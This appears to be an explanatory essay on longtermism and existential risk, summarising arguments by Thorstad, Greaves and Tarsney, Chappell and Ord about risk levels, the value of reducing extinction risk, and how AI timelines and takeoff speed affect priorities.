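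Bostrom's rule would work well if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best, but the paper finds this unlikely. For instance, a permanent dictator could run the world well, badly or anywhere in between, and might never care about what is morally right.

Some choices made this century, such as who owns resources in space and what rights digital minds have, could last for a very long time. The paper suggests putting expiration dates on important treaties, temporarily banning claims on other planets, and spreading power among several countries and companies before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. It also proposes delaying AGI so that people have longer to think. This argument may depend on AI to make institutions permanent, but it fits a gradual route to superintelligence at least as well as a fast one.

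It also doesn't require high risk today, though it does require low risk later. Making every later century 1 percent better is worth 100 centuries if the risk is always 0.01 percent per century, but only 4 percent of a century if the risk is always 20 percent. *High risk, low reward* notes that its models should also count against efforts to improve later centuries, since pessimists can't be sure how long the future they are improving will last.

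Greaves and Tarsney use "minimal longtermism" for the view that only a few risks offer a good way to help the distant future, and "expansive longtermism" for the view that there are many ways. Chappell thinks the expansive view deserves more credit. He cites Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who found that in standard economic models, a disaster permanently reduces the population if it destroys factories and buildings as well as killing people. In those models, a war could do lasting harm even if nobody thought it might cause extinction. But Greaves and Tarsney point out that extinction is obviously permanent, while most attempts to shape the distant future in other ways depend on long and speculative chains of causes.

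How much of this a longtermist needs depends on how strong a conclusion they want. Strong longtermists believe that in today's most important decisions, the best choices are close to the best for the far future and have most of their benefit there. That requires an enormous payoff, and Thorstad argues that reducing existential risk may not provide one for pessimists who give up the time of perils hypothesis. A weaker longtermist only has to show that the long-term future is a key moral priority. Even on the Simple Model, reducing existential risk can be worth years of everyone's lives, which is a great deal by ordinary standards. Thorstad accepts that such work could be quite valuable, and that some of it might be worth doing just for people alive today.

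### If the risk is already low

Longtermists who think existential risk is already low don't need to assume that something will end the time of perils. For example, the superforecasters' median estimate of a 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 works out to about 1.3 percent per century.

A *Summary* of another Thorstad paper, on the mathematics of existential risk, reports two thresholds from a model by Tarsney. If people settle space in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing existential risk is better than a near-term alternative as long as the risk stays below about 1.34 percent per century. If settlers spend a thousand years on each planet before moving on, the threshold drops to about 0.145 percent. The superforecasters' figure is just under the first threshold and well above the second.

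Working on a single danger is also more useful when total risk is low. Suppose engineered pathogens pose a risk of 1 percent per century, and someone permanently eliminates that risk. If other dangers had brought the total to 20 percent, the expected future grows only from 4 centuries to about 4.3. If they had brought it to 1.1 percent, the expected future grows from 90 centuries to 999. According to the *Summary*, Thorstad found that a well-known estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes left out these other dangers.

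Someone who thinks the total risk is 0.01 percent per century would expect to lower it by at most 0.01 percentage points, and may have trouble finding a project that lowers it at all. Improving values and institutions looks relatively better to them, because that work is worth most when humanity is likely to last.

### Urgency and putting AI first

Some longtermist arguments do depend on AI arriving soon or improving quickly, especially those about what to do first. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements over AI risk, describes an argument that later generations will be better placed to deal with a danger centuries away, which is similar to Thorstad's argument about distance. Later generations could have far more to spend, because savings earning 5 percent a year would grow about 130-fold in a century. The case for spending now is much stronger if the decisive events will happen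 within ten years.

Urgency depends more on when AI becomes dangerous than on how fast it improves. A forty-year takeoff that has already begun gives people much more to do now than a week-long takeoff two hundred years away, because bad decisions could become permanent at many points during those forty years. Speed is a separate reason for urgency. Once a fast takeoff starts, people may have no chance to correct their mistakes, in which case they would have to finish the most important safety work beforehand.

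A modest chance that AI will soon become dangerous may be enough to justify acting early. In the comments on Chappell's post, OscarD argues that people should take seriously the possibility that they live at an unusually decisive time, even if they don't consider it likely, because ignoring a real danger is worse than preparing for one that never comes. Chappell broadly agrees, but adds that saving some money for later could also matter a great deal if the decisive time hasn't come yet.

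Longtermists have a similar reason for putting AI ahead of other risks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that many of them consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century, so doubts about the arguments for that risk may weaken the case for longtermism and make work on poverty or global health look better in comparison. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 10 percent from AI and about 3 percent from engineered pandemics. If half of his estimate for AI depended on a fast explosion, someone who ruled that out would be left with 5 percent, and AI would still rank above pandemics. If nine-tenths of it did, only 1 percent would remain, and AI would rank below them.

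The speed of an intelligence explosion matters most to people who expect existential risk to stay high forever. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a doomed humanity might create immense value before it died out, for example by using advanced technology to support huge numbers of happy digital minds. At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 10 chance of surviving a thousand years. The technology would have to arrive early for many of those minds to exist, and a fast intelligence explosion is one of the few ways that could happen.
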